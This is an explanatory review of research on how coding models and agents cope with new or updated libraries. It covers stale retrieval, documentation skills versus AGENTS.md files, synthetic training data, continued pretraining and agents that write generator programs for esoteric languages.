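A search can also return an outdated version of the right function, because an index or cache may lag behind the code. Weng and colleagues tested the effect of outdated code on 17 helper functions from five Python projects, including Flask and Requests. Each function's parameters had changed, usually because one was added or removed. The model had to complete a short piece of code that called the function. Its prompt contained the function's current code, its previous code, both or neither, and did not indicate which was current.

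Given the current code, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote the correct call in all 17 cases and GPT-4.1-mini in 15. With no retrieved code, each wrote one correct call and no outdated ones. Given the old code, Qwen wrote an outdated call in 15 cases and GPT-4.1-mini in 13. In 22 of those 28 answers, the model left out an argument that the current version requires.

The old code barely changed the number of correct answers, which was already close to zero, but it changed the kind of mistake. Without retrieval, the models mostly wrote calls that matched neither version. With the old code in the prompt, they wrote calls that a reviewer could easily accept, although most would crash when run. When the prompt contained both versions, outdated calls fell to 4 of 17 for Qwen and 5 of 17 for GPT-4.1-mini, and the order of the versions didn't affect the totals.

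Seventeen cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the set-up made the effect more likely. Weng and colleagues told the models to rely on the retrieved code and kept only cases that Qwen could solve with the current version. In their earlier trials, strong models often ignored misleading context when the task named the intended function or library state. Even so, the result is a good reason for retrieval systems to record which version each piece describes and to rebuild the index after an upgrade.

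### Documentation that agents don't open

In the experiments above, a program ran the search and the model read the results, whereas an agent has to decide to search. Many coding agents support skills, which are folders of instructions or documentation for a particular kind of task. The harness puts each skill's name and description in the prompt, and the model sees the rest only if it opens the skill. Another common format is AGENTS.md, a text file in the project's main folder that the harness adds to the prompt every time.

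In January 2026, Vercel tested agents on tasks that used new functions in Next.js 16, providing the documentation either in a skill or through an index in AGENTS.md. Agents with the skill passed 53% of the tasks, the same as agents without documentation, and in 56% of cases they never opened it. Instructing them to use the skill raised the share that opened it to over 95% and the pass rate to 79%. With the index in AGENTS.md, the pass rate was 100%.

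The wording of the instruction to use the skill mattered too. One task involved a new way to mark pages for caching, which stores a result for reuse. Agents that were first told to open the skill wrote the page correctly but missed a necessary change to the project's configuration, while agents that were first told to explore the project got both right.

Vercel, which makes the framework, ran this small test itself. It names neither the model nor the number of tasks, but all the pass rates it reports are consistent with a set of 19 tasks. If so, the gap between 79% and 100% is four tasks.

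Vercel's main explanation, that the index removes the decision to look something up, is only partly true. The index lists the names of documentation files, and the agent still has to open them. A skill's description is also in the prompt from the start, but the index shows which topics the documentation covers and comes with an instruction to use it. The result is therefore better evidence for a detailed pointer with a firm instruction than for keeping the documentation itself in the prompt.

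Independent studies confirm that agents often leave skills unopened, although none tests library documentation in the same way. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that Claude loaded 62% of the skills that people had chosen for the task, and 44% when it had to find skills in a large collection. Whether agents use skills evidently depends a great deal on the model. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) gave agents 83 skills for finding flaws in programs that run on blockchains. GPT-5.5 used skills in all 40 audits, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in the same harness, used them in none.

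Agents fail to open skills partly because the descriptions are poor. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 26.4% of skills from public projects had no description telling an agent when to use them. It also points out that the chance of missing a skill grows with the number a task needs. If a task needs four skills and an agent opens each with a probability of 0.6, it opens all four only about 13% of the time, assuming the choices are independent. The paper plans 20,400 trials across four harnesses and two recent models to measure which changes to the descriptions, instructions and tasks affect how often agents open skills.

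Agents doing ordinary work seldom consult reference manuals. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examined 557 real coding sessions. Agents read, searched or wrote documentation in 56.7% of them, but API references made up only 1.3% of these documentation interactions. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md accounted for 35.4% and the agents' own working notes for 25.1%. Only 7.5% of the interactions followed a failure. The study counted files inside the project but not web pages or comments in source code, so agents may consult references more often than these figures suggest. Many sessions probably involved no unfamiliar library at all.

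Skills can work well when agents use them. The short guide that helped Gemini 3.1 Pro so much in Schmid and McDonald's test was also a skill. Google ran that test on its own product, as Vercel did, so the two tests together show that either format can succeed, but not which is better.

In the later results from Next.js, five of the sixteen current agents needed no documentation. Ten of the other eleven improved with it, from 75–93% to 93–100%, and the eleventh, Grok 4.7, stayed at 96%. Older agents often gained more. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, went from 43% to 75% in April 2026.

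These gains are probably somewhat inflated. Next.js describes the second score as the additional tasks that passed with documentation. If it adds those to the earlier passes, the score can't fall, and some of the rise comes from attempts beyond the usual four.

The gap may be shrinking because newer models learned Next.js 16 from public code. *Building Next.js for an agentic future* (Liu, 2026) dates that version to October 2025, so it could be in the training data of models trained in 2026. The gap between older and newer models may be much smaller for a private library.

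### When a file in the prompt helps

An always-present file helps only if it contains something the agent lacks. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no benefit from such files on real projects. When an answer failed only one to four tests, the agent had mostly made design or reasoning errors. For example, one task required renewing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure, which a list of project facts wouldn't have fixed. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with small hand-written programs. Descriptions helped a small model when they stated a rule that the code didn't show, but not when they restated readable code.

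Next.js 16 was an almost ideal case for documentation, because the agents lacked specific facts that a few pages could supply. The same is usually true of an unfamiliar library, but often not of a project built on familiar ones, where a documentation file may waste space or do harm. Red Hat (2026) cites research from ETH Zurich that found automatically generated files full of generic information can lower agents' performance.

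### Documentation inside the package

Vercel's result changed how Next.js distributes its documentation. According to Next.js, version 16.2, released in March 2026, gave new projects an AGENTS.md file that directs agents to documentation for the matching version. The pages are installed with the package, so agents can read them offline, and upgrading Next.js replaces them. This largely prevents the stale-context problem, because the documentation and the code come from the same release.

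Next.js 16.3 extended the arrangement to existing projects. When the development server detects a coding agent, it writes a short notice into AGENTS.md and keeps it up to date. Developers can switch this off. At the same time, Next.js retired the skills that taught agents about the framework and removed similar material from the server that agents use to inspect a running project. It kept skills for long procedures, such as moving a whole site to a new caching system one feature at a time. This division makes sense because a developer asks for such a procedure by name, whereas an agent that needs a fact may not realise that it does.

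The same approach should suit private libraries, since an organisation controls both the package and its documentation. It doesn't help with the many public libraries whose packages include poor documentation or none.

### Cost and prompt length

A file in the prompt takes up space at every step of an agent's work, whether or not the task needs it. Vercel cut its index from about 40 KB to 8 KB without lowering the pass rate. The shorter version is about 2,000 tokens (the units of text that models read and providers charge for), at roughly four characters per token. That is small for one library, but OpenAI's Codex limits its combined instruction files to 32 KiB by default, which four such indexes would fill. Next.js now writes a notice of only a few sentences and leaves the topic list in the documentation folder. This scales better to many libraries, but an agent has to take one more step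 to find the right page.

Retrieval adds text only when a search runs. In Liu and colleagues' system, the five retrieved pieces could total 2,560 words, more than Vercel's whole index, but they stayed in the prompt for only one request. The larger drawbacks are missed searches and the work of keeping the search index current. Controlled comparisons of the combined drawbacks seem to be lacking.

The closest evidence is Griffiths's (2026) test of a twelve-line file of project instructions in *Measuring AGENTS.md*. The agent ran each of two tasks five times with the file and five times without it. The median run with the file had 24% less paid usage on one task and about 10% less on the other. The foundation that published the test also maintains the AGENTS.md format. An earlier comparison, with one run of each kind, had made the file look 41% more expensive on the harder task. Agents' costs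 vary so much between runs that a team choosing between an index and a search system should repeat each task several times before trusting the difference.

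## Can training teach a model a new library?

Training can teach a small model a good part of a new library if the examples show the library in use. Training on the library's source code did little in one experiment and made the models much worse in another. Training can also make a model better at using documentation. This improvement carries over to functions the training didn't cover, but the model still needs their documentation in the prompt.

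Teaching a model a library's facts and teaching it to use documentation are separate training goals. A model that has learned a function's signature can call the function without documentation in the prompt, until a new release changes the signature. A model that is good at using documentation can work from an updated page instead, but it needs the right page every time.

### Writing programs for a library with few users

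A private library comes with source code and usually some documentation, but few programs that call it. In the oracle experiment in *To See is Not to Master*, models given the correct documentation still left most tasks unsolved. The paper then uses language models to write the missing programs.

They first tried the simple approach of putting the complete ndonnx documentation into a prompt and asking DeepSeek-V3 for 200 examples, each a request paired with a solution. In 74% of the examples, the solution used fewer than four of the library's functions, while the researchers' own test tasks need 4.6 on average. In 46%, the code had obvious runtime errors, often because it called functions that don't exist or misused real ones. This is to be expected, since the model that writes the examples can't use the library reliably either, and training on them would teach the mistakes it is meant to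 remove.

Their method, PriCoder, builds the examples up gradually and throws most of the bad ones away:

1. A program picks one to five functions and shows the model their signatures and descriptions. The model writes a request and a solution that uses them.
2. Once there are enough of these, the program picks two or three accepted examples, and the model merges them into a harder one that combines their functions. Two thirds of the final examples come from this step.
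3. Each new example has to pass three checks. The code must parse as valid Python, it must pass at least three tests that the model has written for it, and a model acting as judge must find the request realistic and the solution faithful to it.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the accepted examples, about 20,000 for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda. These training prompts contain only the request, with no documentation.

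In the first step, the program favours functions that appear in few accepted examples. It gives a function that appears in *c* examples the weight 1 / (*c* + 1)^0.7, so a function with nine examples is about a fifth as likely to be chosen as a function with none.

Running the tests removes most of the rejected examples. Between 82% and 98% of the ndonnx examples parsed, depending on the model, but only 15% to 44% of those passed their tests. The judge then accepted nearly all that passed. Multiplying these rates gives an overall acceptance rate of about 42% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and about 13% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. The researchers checked 100 accepted examples by hand and found one bad one.

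Harder examples and better filtering each helped. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder on examples from the simple method, its pass@1 on ndonnx rose from 23% to 33%. Filtering alone raised it to 45%, merging alone to 44%, and both together to 48%. The number of functions per example may matter less than the 74% figure suggests, because the filtered but unmerged examples used only two functions on average and still brought most of the gain. Together, though, those examples covered all 179 functions in the library, while the simple method's examples covered 72.

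### How much PriCoder helped

The table shows pass@1 on the two libraries' test tasks. Each model wrote its own training examples, so none of the gain comes from a stronger model. The documentation is oracle documentation.

| Library | Model | Untrained | Documentation only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ndonnx | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 20.4% | 38.1% | 48.2% | 55.4% |
| ndonnx | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 23.4% | 52.6% | 48.0% | 56.4% |
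| ndonnx | Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 30.4% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| numba-cuda | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 10.6% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 28.7% |
| numba-cuda | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 16.0% | 25.0% | 35.6% | 38.2% |
| numba-cuda | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 13.1% | 23.6% | 27.8% |

The researchers report gains of 13.53 to 31.66 points over the untrained models, but the upper figure is for tasks solved in at least one of five attempts. On first answers, the gains were 13.5 to 27.8 points.

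Training beat documentation in five of the six rows, but the documentation contained no usage examples, which were the most useful kind of documentation in Liu and colleagues' experiments. In a separate run with Qwen and Llama, the prompt held four worked examples from the same pool that the models had trained on. The trained models beat the better of the two prompts (documentation or examples) by 2 to 6 points in three cases and trailed it by 5 in the fourth. Nobody in this study tried a prompt with both signatures and good examples, which I would expect to close most of the remaining gap.

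The gains come from knowledge of the library. When the researchers trained a model on the examples for one library and tested it on the other, it scored about the same as the untrained model or worse, even though the two sets of tasks have a similar format. The trained models also used 62% of the functions that the ndonnx tasks required, compared with 47% for untrained models given the documentation. Practice on whole programs seems to make a model less likely to leave out a necessary step.

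Adding an ordinary search to a trained model mostly didn't help. DeepSeek-Coder scored 48.2% on ndonnx after training and 47.1% when a search was added. The searches found at most 23% of the functions a task needed, so they mainly added irrelevant text. The researchers also point out that the models were trained without documentation in the prompt but tested with it.

### Why source code alone isn't enough

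The same researchers also trained Qwen and Llama on source code, an obvious choice because every library has it. They gave the models each function's name, signature and description and trained them to write its implementation. Both models got worse on both libraries. Qwen fell from 16.0% to 2.4% on numba-cuda, and Llama from 15.9% to 5.6% on ndonnx. This training shows how a library's functions are implemented, but the tasks require calling them. It may also have taught the models to write library internals whenever a request mentioned the library.

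*Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines source code with usage examples, which makes it possible to see what each contributes. The study used four open-source projects, three in C++ and one in Python, that began after the tested models' training cutoffs. Its method, UCD-Training, maps the dependencies among a project's files, classes and functions, then trains the model in two stages.

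The first stage is continued pretraining on the project's source files. The program arranges the files so that those that depend on each other appear in the same training text. The second stage is fine-tuning on three kinds of exercises, which DeepSeek-V3.1 helped to write, along with the reasoning that leads to each answer:

- statements about how two parts of the project are related, with paraphrases and some false versions
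- exam-style questions and programming tasks, built around combinations of functions that appear together in the project's own tests
- function-writing tasks made by splitting those tests into a piece of code to write and a check that it works

Using the project's tests is a good choice because they are often the only code that calls a new library. The maintainers wrote them, so the tests combine its functions in sensible ways.

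After this training, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights solved 38.5% of the 252 test tasks, averaged over the four projects. When Ou and colleagues kept the first stage but replaced the exercises with general coding data, the average was about 9%, and the score was below 1% on two of the C++ projects. Source code alone taught the model very little it could use, except on Hexi, a fairly simple library for handling binary data, where it solved 24%. Of the three kinds of exercises, those built around combinations of functions mattered most. Without them, the score on the Python project fell from 55% to 26%.

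Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model from September 2025, solved 9.1% of the tasks unaided and 21.4% with a search program that added similar code from the project to its prompt. The trained 14-billion-weight model beat it, which is good evidence that training stored something useful. The result is weaker evidence against supplying the information in the prompt, because the search only returned code that resembled the request, and Claude couldn't open files, follow a function to its definition or run anything, as an agent would. The training exercises also drew on the same projects' function combinations as the test tasks, so the exercises may be more like the test tasks than a developer's requests would be.

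### Learning a whole language

Gleam and MoonBit, the young languages in which models without further training solved about 1% of the hardest exercises, have more public code available for training than a private library would. Giagnorio and colleagues collected 2,159 Gleam repositories and 262 MoonBit repositories, plus the official documentation, and removed files that overlapped with the test exercises. That left 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit.

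They trained models on this material in two ways. For fine-tuning, they extracted functions that had a written description and taught the model to produce the function from the description. Few functions had descriptions, so this used only 3.6 million tokens of Gleam and 0.5 million of MoonBit. Continued pretraining could use all the material, including whole files and the documentation.

But continued pretraining has a side effect. Companies make an assistant in two steps: they train a base model, which continues text, and then instruction-tune it so that it answers requests. Further training on raw code can damage this second ability. Giagnorio and colleagues therefore trained the base model on the new language and added the instruction tuning back afterwards by simple arithmetic on the weights:

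new weight = weight after language training + (instruction-tuned weight − original base weight)

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the instruction-tuned version and 0.46 after the base model is trained on MoonBit. Instruction tuning raised it by 0.03, so the new weight is 0.46 + 0.03 = 0.49. The calculation is the same for every weight and doesn't need a graphics processor. It rests on the assumption that the changes from the two kinds of training can be added together. It also requires the weights of both the base model and its instruction-tuned version, which rules out closed models. Alibaba hadn't released a base version of the 32-billion-weight Qwen 3, so the team had to use the 8-billion one.

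The table shows pass@1 on the hardest exercises for Qwen 2.5 Coder with 32 billion weights.

| Method | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Language manual in the prompt | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Fine-tuning on described functions | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Continued pretraining of the base model | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Continued pretraining plus the weight difference | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Averaged over both languages and both model sizes, continued pretraining reached about 15%, and adding the weight difference raised this to just over 25%. With the difference added, the smaller model rose from 4% to 22% on Gleam but stayed at 20% on MoonBit, where its syntax errors more than tripled, from 545 to 1,863. It seems that in a small model the instruction tuning can overwrite part of what the model has just learned about the language.

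These are large gains from little data. After training, the larger model did as well in MoonBit as it does in Racket (33%), a language with more than fifty times as many public repositories. Training also worked where prompting with documentation did badly. The manual in the table was close to the best that prompting could offer, because GPT-4.1 wrote it from the documentation pages relevant to the test exercises and the researchers checked it by hand. A current model would probably get more out of such a manual than Qwen 2.5 Coder, which dates from 2024.

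There is little reason to expect the same gains for a new Python library, because much of what the models learned was grammar, and a model already knows Python's. Syntax errors caused most failures before training but less than 20% after either kind of training. The training material also consisted largely of programs that other people had written in the language, unlike a library's source code. This is probably why continued pretraining worked so much better here than it did for Ou and colleagues, whose projects had hardly any outside users.

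### Training a model to use documentation

The studies above tried to put facts into the weights. Liu and colleagues looked at whether training on some functions helps a model with others. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on 1,502 NovelAPIBench tasks covering 722 functions, then tested it on 348 tasks covering 178 other functions.

They compared two kinds of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the model to solve a task without documentation. Retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT) added documentation for the right function and two wrong ones to the training prompt, in random order. One time in five, they omitted the documentation for the right function. They also tested three knowledge-editing methods. The table shows pass@1 on the functions outside the training set.

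| Method | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.3% | 71.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.3% | 82.8% |
| RAFT | 1.7% | 85.3% |
| GRACE (editing) | 0.3% | 70.1% |
| MEMIT (editing) | 1.7% | 72.1% |
| AlphaEdit-LoRA (editing) | 1.1% | 75.6% |

Fine-tuning raised scores by 11.5 and 14.1 points when the model had the documentation, and by almost nothing when it didn't. Practice with one function doesn't teach a model the name of another, so the training improved something other than recall.

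It is less clear what the model learned. RAFT trains the model to pick the right page from several, but ordinary fine-tuning did nearly as well without showing it any documentation, so reading skill can't fully explain the gain. The untrained model bypassed the documented function in 6.9% of tasks, while both trained models did so in 0.3%. If all of those tasks became passes, they would account for about half of the gain. The trained models also made fewer mistakes in the code around the call. Of the untrained model's 37 failures of that kind, ordinary fine-tuning fixed 16 and RAFT fixed 24.

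Learning to call the library is useful if the user wants it called, but some of the gain may be adaptation to the benchmark, which fails any answer that bypasses the target function. The training and test groups also contained different functions from the same libraries. A model that had practised on dozens of fastmcp functions was then tested on others from the same package, so it may have picked up the package's conventions. It remains open whether the gain would carry over to a library missing from the training.

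A larger model may need this training less. With full documentation and no extra training, the 14-billion-weight version scored about the same on its own set of tasks as the fine-tuned smaller model did, so fine-tuning helped about as much as doubling the model's size.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model on the same functions that appear in the test. Without documentation, it scored 17.6 points higher than when trained on other functions. Fine-tuning can therefore store some facts, but adding documentation to the prompt raised the same model's score by about 71 points. PriCoder's larger gains suggest that the amount of practice matters, since it used thousands of examples per library, while NovelAPIBench has about two tasks per function.

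### Editing and unlearning

Knowledge editing is meant to update a model with less computation than retraining. MEMIT calculates weight changes across several layers that should insert many facts at once. AlphaEdit limits such changes to directions that should not affect the model's other knowledge, and Liu and colleagues adapted this idea to fine-tuning. GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged, stores its edits separately, and applies them when an input resembles an edited one.

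None of the three improved significantly on the untrained model. The best, AlphaEdit-LoRA, gained 4.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 9.4. But the test used functions that nobody had edited. An edit is supposed to change one fact and leave everything else untouched, so there was little reason for it to help with other functions. The result shows that editing doesn't teach the general skill, but it is very little evidence of whether editing can store a new signature.

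Unlearning addresses the opposite problem, in which a model keeps using old calls it learned in training. Liu and colleagues cite CURE, a method by Tran and colleagues (2026) that trains a model to drop deprecated calls. But an outdated call is wrong only for some users. For example, `bw` is correct in a project that still runs on an old version of seaborn. A company that has upgraded all its projects could safely remove the old call from its own model, but the maker of a general assistant couldn't, because all users share the same weights. A prompt, by contrast, can name a different version for each project.

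Liu and colleagues left out reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. ReCode (2025) uses it to train models to apply the update notes in their prompts. This seems to suit changing libraries better than unlearning does, because the model keeps the old call and learns when to replace it.

### What training costs

Teaching each model ndonnx with PriCoder took 125 to 219 GPU-hours, or about a day on a server with eight Nvidia A100 processors. Nearly all of that time went to writing and filtering examples. Fine-tuning took about 35 to 40 minutes on two processors because the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Ou and colleagues, who retrained all the weights, used 32 processors.

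An organisation could spend less by training on fewer examples. With 1,000 examples instead of 40,000, DeepSeek-Coder got about half of the improvement on ndonnx. The examples can also be reused when a better model comes out, so switching models means repeating only the training, which is the cheap step. Examples written by Qwen2.5-Coder 7B raised the 14-billion-weight version from 25% to 53%. One model can also learn several codebases. Ou and colleagues trained a single model on all four projects, and it solved 36.0% of the tasks, compared with 38.5% for four separate models.

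### Forgetting and the next release

Training on one library can make a model worse at other coding tasks. After PriCoder training, the three models' scores on two standard sets of short Python exercises fell in 10 of 12 cases. The average drop over all 12 was 2.3 points, and the largest was 6.4. Qwen's scores fell further when the training examples weren't filtered, which is another reason not to train on examples that don't run. Ou and colleagues mixed general data into both stages of their training to limit such losses.

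The researchers compared PriCoder's losses with those of three retrieval systems, which lowered scores on the same exercises by 8 to 32 points. In one case, the model was asked to check whether all the keys in a dictionary had the same letter case, but it wrote a program for a graphics processor after the retrieval system added pages about numba-cuda to the prompt. The comparison favours training, though, because the systems inserted library documentation into every prompt, even when the task had nothing to do with the library. An agent that opens documentation only when it needs it would avoid these losses.

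New releases are the bigger problem for training. Upgrading a package also updates any documentation shipped inside it, as with Next.js, but doesn't change a model's weights. If a private library renames a parameter after the organisation has trained a model on thousands of examples, the model will have thoroughly learned the wrong name, and errors learned this well are the hardest to correct in small models.

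None of the studies here updated a trained model for a new release of its library, so it is unknown how much work this takes. PriCoder's design suggests a way to reduce that work. Every training example comes with tests, so an organisation could rerun them on the new version, discard the examples that fail and write new ones for the functions that changed. Rerunning the tests would miss changes that don't break them, such as a new default colour.

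For a team that can use a strong current model, documentation in the prompt is the better first choice, because recent agents did well on Next.js with it. Training makes more sense for an organisation that must keep its code on its own machines and therefore runs a smaller open model, particularly if its library is stable and its developers use it every day. Such an organisation should still provide the documentation, because the PriCoder models did best with both training and documentation in all six combinations of model and library.

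## How far do running code and reading source help an agent?

Running code and reading source can help a lot, but mostly for models that are already strong. With an interpreter, the best agents of early 2026 solved nearly every exercise in programming languages where a single attempt almost always failed, while weaker agents with the same tools still failed most of them. The gains are smaller on real frameworks. In one 2026 benchmark, the best agent solved about a third of the tasks, and the same model without tools solved 6%.

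### What an agent can check for itself

A model that gives a single answer has only its weights and its prompt. An agent can also examine the library, because an installed Python package usually includes its source code. Suppose an agent has to draw the seaborn violin plot and isn't sure how to set the bandwidth. It can print the function's signature and find `bw_adjust`. If the parameter's effect is unclear, it can open the source, draw a trial chart from made-up data, read any warning and revise the call. These steps work even if the library's documentation is poor or out of date, which helps explain why agents in GitChameleon 2.0 usually did better with a sandbox.

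### Exercises in Brainfuck

Esoteric languages, designed as jokes or puzzles, are an extreme test of this ability. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move a pointer along a row of memory cells, add or subtract one, read or print a character, and loop. Befunge-98 programs run in any direction across a grid. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like scripts of plays.

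In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models 80 short exercises, such as adding two integers, in each of five esoteric languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python. In the esoteric languages, with the language's documentation in the prompt, models solved between 0% and 6.2% of the exercises in a single attempt. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. When a model could compare its program's output with the expected output and revise up to five times, the best score was 11.2%.

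Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, then gave six coding agents the same exercises in four of the languages. Each agent worked through all 80 exercises in one session. It could edit files, keep them for later exercises, and run the interpreter any number of times. It could submit three answers per exercise, which the team scored on six tests whose inputs and expected outputs the agent never saw.

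OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% across the four languages, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 66.3%, GPT-5.4 mini 32.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 24.7%, and Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, 11.3%. Repeating the sessions changed no score by more than 2 exercises out of 80. The table shows the two models tested in both studies.

| Model and set-up | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare |
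|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one answer | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4, up to five revisions | 6.2% | 11.2% | 0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4, agent | 98.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5, one answer | 0% | 2.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Kimi K2.5, up to five revisions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Kimi K2.5, agent | 5.0% | 6.3% | 31.3% | 2.5% |

The two models do almost equally badly when they give single answers, and they score close together on SWE-bench Verified, at 78.2% and 76.8%. Neither kind of test shows how much they differ when they have to work out an unfamiliar language for themselves.

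The scores of zero on Whitespace are probably misleading. Sharma and Chopra attribute them to the scarcity of Whitespace code in training data, but even Haiku 4.5 solved 81% of the exercises as an agent, when it could use a script to write the invisible characters. The reference card in the prompt evidently contained enough information, and much of the difficulty was in writing out the program correctly.

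### Programs that write programs

The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly. The prompt did not suggest this technique, which is called metaprogramming.

Brainfuck has no variables, so a programmer has to remember what each cell holds and where the pointer is. With the pointer at cell 0, `>[-<+>]<` adds the contents of cell 1 to cell 0. The code moves the pointer right, repeatedly subtracts one from cell 1 and adds one to cell 0 until cell 1 is zero, then moves the pointer back. If the cells were nine apart, every arrow would become nine arrows, and one miscount would break everything after it. A Python program can name the cells, track the pointer, and work out the arrows.

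Opus 4.6 switched to this method at the fourth exercise, which was to add two integers. Its first attempt, a handwritten program of 1,884 bytes, failed. It then wrote a small Python library that produced a 24,500-byte Brainfuck program, which passed all six tests. It reused the library for later exercises. For Whitespace, it built a generator before attempting the first exercise.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the two best agents after forbidding generators. On Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved exercises to 27, and GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29. When they instead required the generator to be in JavaScript or Rust, GPT-5.4 still solved at least 77, and Opus 4.6 solved 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust. So the benefit comes from working in a familiar language, which needn't be Python.

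The size of the drop is a little uncertain because the team enforced the ban by taking away the agents' shell, which also stopped them from running other scripts, such as ones that create test inputs. Even so, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the Brainfuck exercises without generators, about six times as many as with five rounds of revision. A session with repeated trials helps even without generators, and generators account for most of the remaining gain.

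### Advice or working code

Weaker agents might not have thought of using a generator. To test this, Sharma and colleagues gave three of them written advice, based on Opus 4.6's sessions, to write a generator, build reusable parts and test locally. A second version added a small Python library of reusable parts, taken mostly from Opus 4.6's work, but no solved exercises. The table shows how many of 80 exercises each agent solved.

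| Agent | Brainfuck, no help | Advice | Advice and library | Befunge-98, no help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice changed almost nothing. Agents that received it often wrote generators, but the generators produced faulty code or the agents patched the output by hand. With the library, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.6 on Brainfuck and beat it on Befunge-98. The library came from sessions on these same exercises, so it contained the parts they needed. A general-purpose library might have helped less.

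The result is also relevant to ordinary libraries, because the helper library was itself new to Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, and they learned to use it from its files and a short guide. It was a small Python library made for the job, the kind an organisation could write to go with a difficult internal system.

More interpreter runs didn't make up for a weak model. As the limit per exercise rose from 3 runs to 5, 15, 30 and finally no limit, Opus 4.6 improved, but Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom. Producing more output didn't explain the gap either, since Opus 4.6 solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 exercises with about half the output that Sonnet 4.6 used.

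### How much is an esoteric language like a library?

Sharma and colleagues present these languages as stand-ins for private languages, configuration formats and internal APIs, which are also rare in public code. The comparison is good in one respect, because in both cases the agent has a description of the rules and can run code to check its understanding.

Learning Brainfuck is very different from learning a software framework, though. All of Brainfuck fits on a reference card in the prompt, so the agents never had to search for a fact, while a framework can have hundreds of thousands of lines of source. The exercises were also easy to check. An agent that has to sort a list can make one up and work out the correct answer, but it often can't know in advance what a machine-learning framework should return. The agents also had no outdated version of Brainfuck to unlearn, as they might with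 a framework.

The generator has no exact equivalent for a Python library either, because the model already writes in a familiar language. The closest thing is a layer of helper functions that handles the library's awkward requirements, such as converting every input to the right type.

The closed models may also have seen a fair amount of Brainfuck. About 2,000 public repositories are tagged with the language's name, compared with 11 for Shakespeare. But GPT-5.4 scored 100% on Shakespeare too, so exposure can't explain much of its success.

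### Real frameworks

*KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests searching, which the Brainfuck tasks don't require. It covers 11 software frameworks, nine of them created since March 2024, and includes each one's documentation, source code and examples. The coding tasks use 131 functions, averaging about 52 lines, from 25 projects built on these frameworks. The model receives a function's description and signature and must write a body that passes the tests. These tasks cover four fields: reinforcement learning, building agents, retrieval, and making models smaller or faster. Two other fields have only multiple-choice questions.

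The table shows pass@1, averaged over the four fields.

| Model | Set-up | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No tools | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenHands | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-agent | 18.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | No tools | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | SWE-agent | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | OpenHands | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | No help | 7.5% |
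| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Fine-tuning on the raw material | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Fine-tuning on requests paired with code | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Keyword search | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Embedding search | 8.8% |

Agents look like the best remedy here, but the best one used Sonnet 4.5, while Jiang and colleagues tried fine-tuning and retrieval only on a much weaker 7-billion-parameter model from 2024. Nobody tested Sonnet 4.5 with retrieved pages and no tools, so it is unclear how well it would have done with documentation alone.

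Comparing rows for the same model is fairer. Tools multiplied Sonnet 4.5's score by three to six but slightly lowered the score of the 32-billion-weight Qwen model, the same split as with the esoteric languages. Jiang and colleagues found that agents based on Qwen lost track of the task and got stuck repeating the same searches.

The harness mattered far more on these frameworks than on esoteric languages. On the frameworks, Claude Code scored almost twice as high as the other two harnesses with the same model. On esoteric languages, Sharma and colleagues moved their two best agents to a different harness, and neither lost more than 2 of 80 exercises. A plausible reason is that an agent has to find the relevant code in a framework, which depends on the search tools and how the harness directs their use.

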